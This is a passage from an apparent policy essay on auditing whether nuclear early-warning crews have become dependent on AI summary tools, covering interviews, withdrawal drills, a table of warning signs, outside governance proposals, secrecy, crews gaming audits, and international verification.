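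Auditors would interview crew members one at a time, without their commander, and promise not to punish them for honest answers. They might ask an officer to describe the first minute of work after the tool failed, or to say who taught them to read the raw data. Officers who have recently left may speak more freely. Interviews matter because crews can know about a problem long before senior leaders do, as many officers at Malmstrom knew about the cheating. But people can be sincerely wrong about their own abilities, so auditors should follow the interviews with a withdrawal drill for the duties that seem most at risk.

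The findings should go to someone outside the operating command, because the commander who shortened the deadline or gave up the analysts would otherwise judge the result. In the United States, they could go to the Pentagon's inspector general, a senior civilian official, or the congressional committees that already receive classified briefings. A 2010 U.S. Navy instruction refers to an agreement under which the support staff of the national nuclear command system could observe the Navy's weapons inspections, so there is precedent for outside observers with the right clearances.

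That official would then decide whether to restore the fallback or accept the dependence. The procedure Hayes describes for weapon tests could serve as a model. A service that can't carry out enough tests has to request a waiver, explain in writing what risk this creates and how it plans to reduce that risk, and update the waiver if those plans change. Requiring a similar document for a warning tool would stop dependence from growing unnoticed, even if the crew still needed the tool.

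An audit like this could establish that a crew depends on a tool for a particular task, but not that a whole command system is free of dependence. Shanahan points out that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, and so considers exercises "crucial, yet insufficient".

### Warning signs

A full audit would take months, so commanders also need signs of where to look first. Each sign below could have a harmless cause.

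| Sign | Who can see it | Innocent explanation | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews keep postponing practice without the tool | Training office | A temporary shortage of instructors | Run a withdrawal drill now |
| Engineers treat an outage of an "optional" tool as an emergency | Maintenance staff | They treat every fault in a warning centre that way | Review the reports that crews sent during past outages |
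| Commanders shortened a deadline after the tool arrived | Operations planners | A new type of missile left less time | Time an unaided crew against both deadlines |
| Nobody minds that an analyst's post is vacant | Personnel manager | There is less work to do | Count the people the fallback procedure requires |
| Only the oldest officers can explain the raw data | Instructors | Recruits learn it later in the course | Test recruits after they finish |
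| Two sources never disagree | Data engineers | Both are very accurate | Put a fault into one in an isolated copy and see whether the other changes |
| Briefings repeat the tool's wording | People who receive the briefings | The command requires a standard format | Ask the officer which sources support each statement |
| The fallback instructions name equipment that has gone | Technical writers | A newer version exists elsewhere | Have a crew follow the instructions step by step |
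| Every unit gets top marks | Inspectors | The units are very good | Set a harder test without notice |

Hardly anyone can see more than one or two of these signs, and Rasmussen found a similar problem in the ferry disaster he analysed. One official could therefore collect the signs from each office every few months.

A single sign of dependence is weak evidence. Suppose one crew in ten is dependent on its tool, and a certain sign appears in 60 per cent of dependent crews and 20 per cent of others. A crew that shows the sign has a 25 per cent chance of being dependent. With two such signs the chance is 50 per cent, if the signs occur independently. Often they won't, because a staff shortage could explain both a vacant post and a postponed practice.

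### Proposals from outside

Specialists have begun to propose new forms of oversight, though mostly to address AI errors or loss of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that workshop participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in nuclear command. A secret process might exist without their knowledge.

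The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, written by one of its policy fellows, proposes that several defence and nuclear agencies write a standard method for assessing AI tools, including tests of automation bias in operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply the method. The memo also recommends that the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, join the council of senior officials that endorses requirements for nuclear weapons.

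Realistic tests of this kind would improve on most of the laboratory evidence. But the operators would have the tool throughout, so the tests would measure how well they supervise it, not what they could do without it. Adding a group of equally tired operators without the tool would fill this gap at modest cost. Strategic Command's role is harder to fix, because its staff know the work better than anyone but would be assessing tools that their own commander calls integral to the mission.

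In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggest that any future fail-safe review should consider technical failures of AI models. They also want safety standards that apply throughout the life of a nuclear weapon, with regular reviews, and stricter rules for riskier uses, as in the European Union's AI Act. Regular reviews would help most with drift, because they would bring examiners back after crews had grown used to a tool. But a risk-based system could miss drift if regulators classed a summary tool as low risk because it doesn't launch weapons or make recommendations.

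Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, proposes that governments assess AI's risks as part of a country's wider nuclear posture. The same tool could be far more dangerous in a country that plans to fire before enemy warheads land than in one prepared to wait. An audit that found a crew dependent on its tool could therefore lead a government to change the crew's deadline for decisions as well as provide more training.

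Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further and calls for independent audits to make sure that forces follow best practice, but doesn't define best practice. If it meant only that a person approves each report, the imaginary crew would pass. Kimball also wants military officials from the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they have reduced the risks. In a speech two months earlier, he had suggested that these reports go to a standing group of governmental experts from different countries, which could also discuss limits on the tools. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November feature in its magazine, likewise argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

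The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of advanced AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. The Pentagon also had 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. A tool that summarises sensor data is not a weapon, so even a strict new directive might not cover it.

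### Secrecy and exposed weaknesses

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to outside scrutiny, and it has increased. For decades the public could learn how Air Force units had done in nuclear inspections, but in 2017 the service classified the grades, including passes, to avoid revealing weaknesses to adversaries. Aftergood quotes Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that decades of publication had done no reported harm and that the change would conveniently hide embarrassing failures. The new rule also stopped commanders from mentioning the grades in awards and decorations, which might slightly reduce the pressure for a perfect score.

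Kristensen's point is persuasive for overall grades but less so for a dependence audit. Learning that a bomber wing failed an inspection would help an enemy little, but a list of the tools that warning crews can't do without would show which ones to attack. Such a list could be sensitive even if every entry were already public. Strategic Command made a similar argument when it released the testing instruction, withholding some unclassified passages on the grounds that together they would reveal classified information.

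This is a reason to keep the findings secret, but not to avoid looking for them. The crew would be just as dependent if its own government didn't know, and an enemy might find out first. Auditors can hold security clearances, as the fail-safe reviewers presumably did. Su and colleagues point out that regulators can impose higher standards even in classified settings. Research on methods could often be public. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends publishing research on fail-safe measures for AI unless doing so would harm national security.

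The government could also publish the date of each audit, the body that carried it out and the questions it asked, but not the answers. Citizens would then know whether anyone had looked for dependence on automation, though they would have to trust officials to act on what the auditors found.

### Gaming the audit

Crews and commanders might learn to pass a dependence audit the way officers at Malmstrom learned to pass their tests. A unit could keep a few specialists in the old method and put them on duty whenever auditors came. Military practice already includes some defences. Guidance from the U.S. Navy (2015) provides for inspections with little or no notice, and Strategic Command wants the weapons it tests to be a random sample of the deployed force over the long term. Auditors could also choose crews at random and test whoever was on the roster that day.

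Inspectors could reduce the temptation to cheat by reporting results for a whole force instead of for named officers, and by withholding the results from promotion boards. But commanders would still have to remove an officer who was dangerously bad at the job, so crews could never be sure that the results would not affect them. Some gaming would do no harm. If a unit prepared for a surprise drill by practising without the tool every week, the audit would have achieved its purpose.

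### Rivals who cannot check one another

International reporting is harder because governments can't verify one another's software. Lin includes the difficulty of verification among his main principles. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a government could show them one version of a program and run another. Letting foreigners examine the real program would also help them find its flaws. Dependence would be even harder to verify, because it is partly a matter of crews' skill, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to test.

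The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither the talks nor the channel includes any means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

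Reports to an international expert body could work in a similar way. A government might state that it tests warning crews without their AI tools every year, and that someone outside the operating command sees the results. Its own legislators and auditors could check the claim, even though rivals couldn't. Governments might also agree on what "in the loop" means for a warning officer without revealing anything about their software. Even these steps may be too much to expect, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the United Nations resolution that proposed voluntary reporting.

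Su and colleagues suggest agreements about behaviour as an alternative to limits on technology, and cite the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. That agreement is a less useful model for dependence on automation, because each navy could watch how the other's ships behaved, whereas nobody can watch a drill inside another country's command bunker.

A dependence audit doesn't need a treaty, which is the best reply to the verification problem. American crews who can recognise a false warning make everyone safer, whether or not Chinese or Russian crews can do the same. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has taken this approach with fail-safe reviews, which each country can carry out alone. According to its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, NTI has held workshops on them with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A government might still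 fear that slower, more careful crews would put it at a disadvantage against a rival that relied fully on automation. That fear could discourage it from restoring a longer deadline, but would be no reason to avoid testing what its crews can do within the present one.
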